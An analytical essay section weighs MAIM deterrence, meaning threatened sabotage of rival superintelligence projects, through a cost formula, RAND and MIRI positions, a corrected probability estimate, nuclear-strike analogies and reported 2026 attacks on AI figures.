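A state could reasonably ignore a threat of sabotage even if the sabotage would probably work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that halting a project is about as bad for a state as suffering the attack, because the state loses the project either way.

A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Let G be the value of reaching superintelligence first, q the probability that sabotage stops the project, and C any further cost of an attack, such as wasted investment or a wider war. Compared with halting, continuing is worthwhile on average if

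(1 − q)G > qC

If the state loses nothing more when sabotage succeeds (C is zero), it should continue as long as the sabotage might fail. If sabotage works nine times in ten, C has to be at least a ninth of G, the gain from success, to deter the state. That is still an enormous loss when G is lasting world dominance.

The MIRI essay reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. It argues that threats against AI projects alone would probably be too weak, so governments would also have to threaten other targets, which would greatly increase the risk of war. It also sees some hope, because leaders may be more cautious than an average suggests and refuse to gamble on a project that will probably fail. A government that believed it might lose control of superintelligence should also place less value on building it first.

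Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over ambiguous signs. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That may be true, but it does not show that threatening sabotage would reduce the danger. Their case that it would rests on gradual warnings, talks and inspections, which might reduce the risk even without threats.

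### Protecting projects or leaving them exposed

Better security would make AI projects harder to sabotage, but it could also leave rivals with only more dangerous threats. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone. Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for MIRI's Technical Governance Team in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that deterrence by sabotage would require security strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's work. They expect slower AI development under this arrangement but rate its risk of war as high, and they prefer an international system for halting dangerous work.

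Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and he would hide, disperse and defend the American facilities in case the promises are broken. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he sees less need for a way to stop a rival at the last moment.

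*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, similarly focuses on making American AI more resilient rather than restricting the pace of progress. If such measures worked, an attack would cause less delay and be less tempting.

### An estimate of the chance of delay

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the arguments and estimates the chance that MAIM will happen, taking the United States as the leader and China as the likely attacker. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM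 slows AI by at least six months.

The chance of a six-month delay should be higher by his own definitions. The second step already includes the delay, so the first two steps are enough, and they give 42 per cent. Whether the United States then backs down affects how much longer the delay lasts. The chance could be higher still if the threat alone persuaded the United States to slow down before China attacked.

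A six-month delay to American AI may delay the field by less than six months. If China is four months behind and keeps working, the first superintelligence arrives at most four months late. Delaney thinks China would probably agree to slow its work in return for American restraint, which could delay the field by six months or more.

### How far the nuclear cases apply

The Allies could disrupt Germany's heavy water supply, and Israel could cripple Iraq's reactor project, because each depended on a single site that was hard to replace. The nearest equivalent in AI is chip manufacturing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a figure of 92 per cent for Taiwan's share of the most advanced production in 2019. TSMC's chairman has said that its factories could not operate after an invasion, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Moving production elsewhere would take years.

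A chip shortage would affect every developer that buys chips, so the delay could exceed one developer's lead over another. But attacking chip factories would be a poor way to deter one rival, since it would also hurt the attacker's allies and perhaps its own companies. Existing chips would keep working, so the delay might take months to appear.

Software is harder to destroy than nuclear material. The heavy water that Germany lost in Lake Tinn could not be copied, but a trained model is a set of files, and a developer can keep copies in several places. An attack on a data centre would destroy computing power but probably not the model or the researchers' knowledge. A rival could also steal a copy of the model, which could narrow the leader's advantage without delaying anyone.

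Nuclear programmes that were attacked also had no rival a few months behind that could overtake them. Critics of MAIM put the American lead over China in AI at only months, and the United States has several developers, so sabotaging one might hardly delay the field.

Timing may be an even greater problem for MAIM. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the successful attacks on nuclear programmes came well before the target was close to a bomb, whereas an intelligence recursion would come near the end of the path to superintelligence. The MIRI essay suggests setting limits much earlier, on advanced chip production or on the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. An earlier limit would leave more time to act, but enforcing it would be harder to justify and, as the essay admits, it would also delay some of AI's benefits.

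Hendrycks and Khoja published their comparison with Iran three months after the 2025 bombing. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the following February, which suggests that an attacker might have to strike repeatedly. Unlike Iran, Iraq and Syria, the United States and China have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so either would have more reason to hesitate before attacking the other than the past cases suggest.

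### Attacks by individuals in 2026

In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. Two days later, two people allegedly fired shots at the house, though it was unclear whether Altman was their target. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports these attacks and another in Indianapolis, where someone shot at a councilman's home and left a note that read "no data centers". The councilman had supported a data centre.

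The article mentions no effect on OpenAI's research or on the Indianapolis project, so it is not evidence that either was delayed. It also describes a town near St Louis where voters removed every incumbent council member on the ballot after the council approved a data centre. Such peaceful opposition could delay construction by changing who grants the permits, but the article reports no delay there either.
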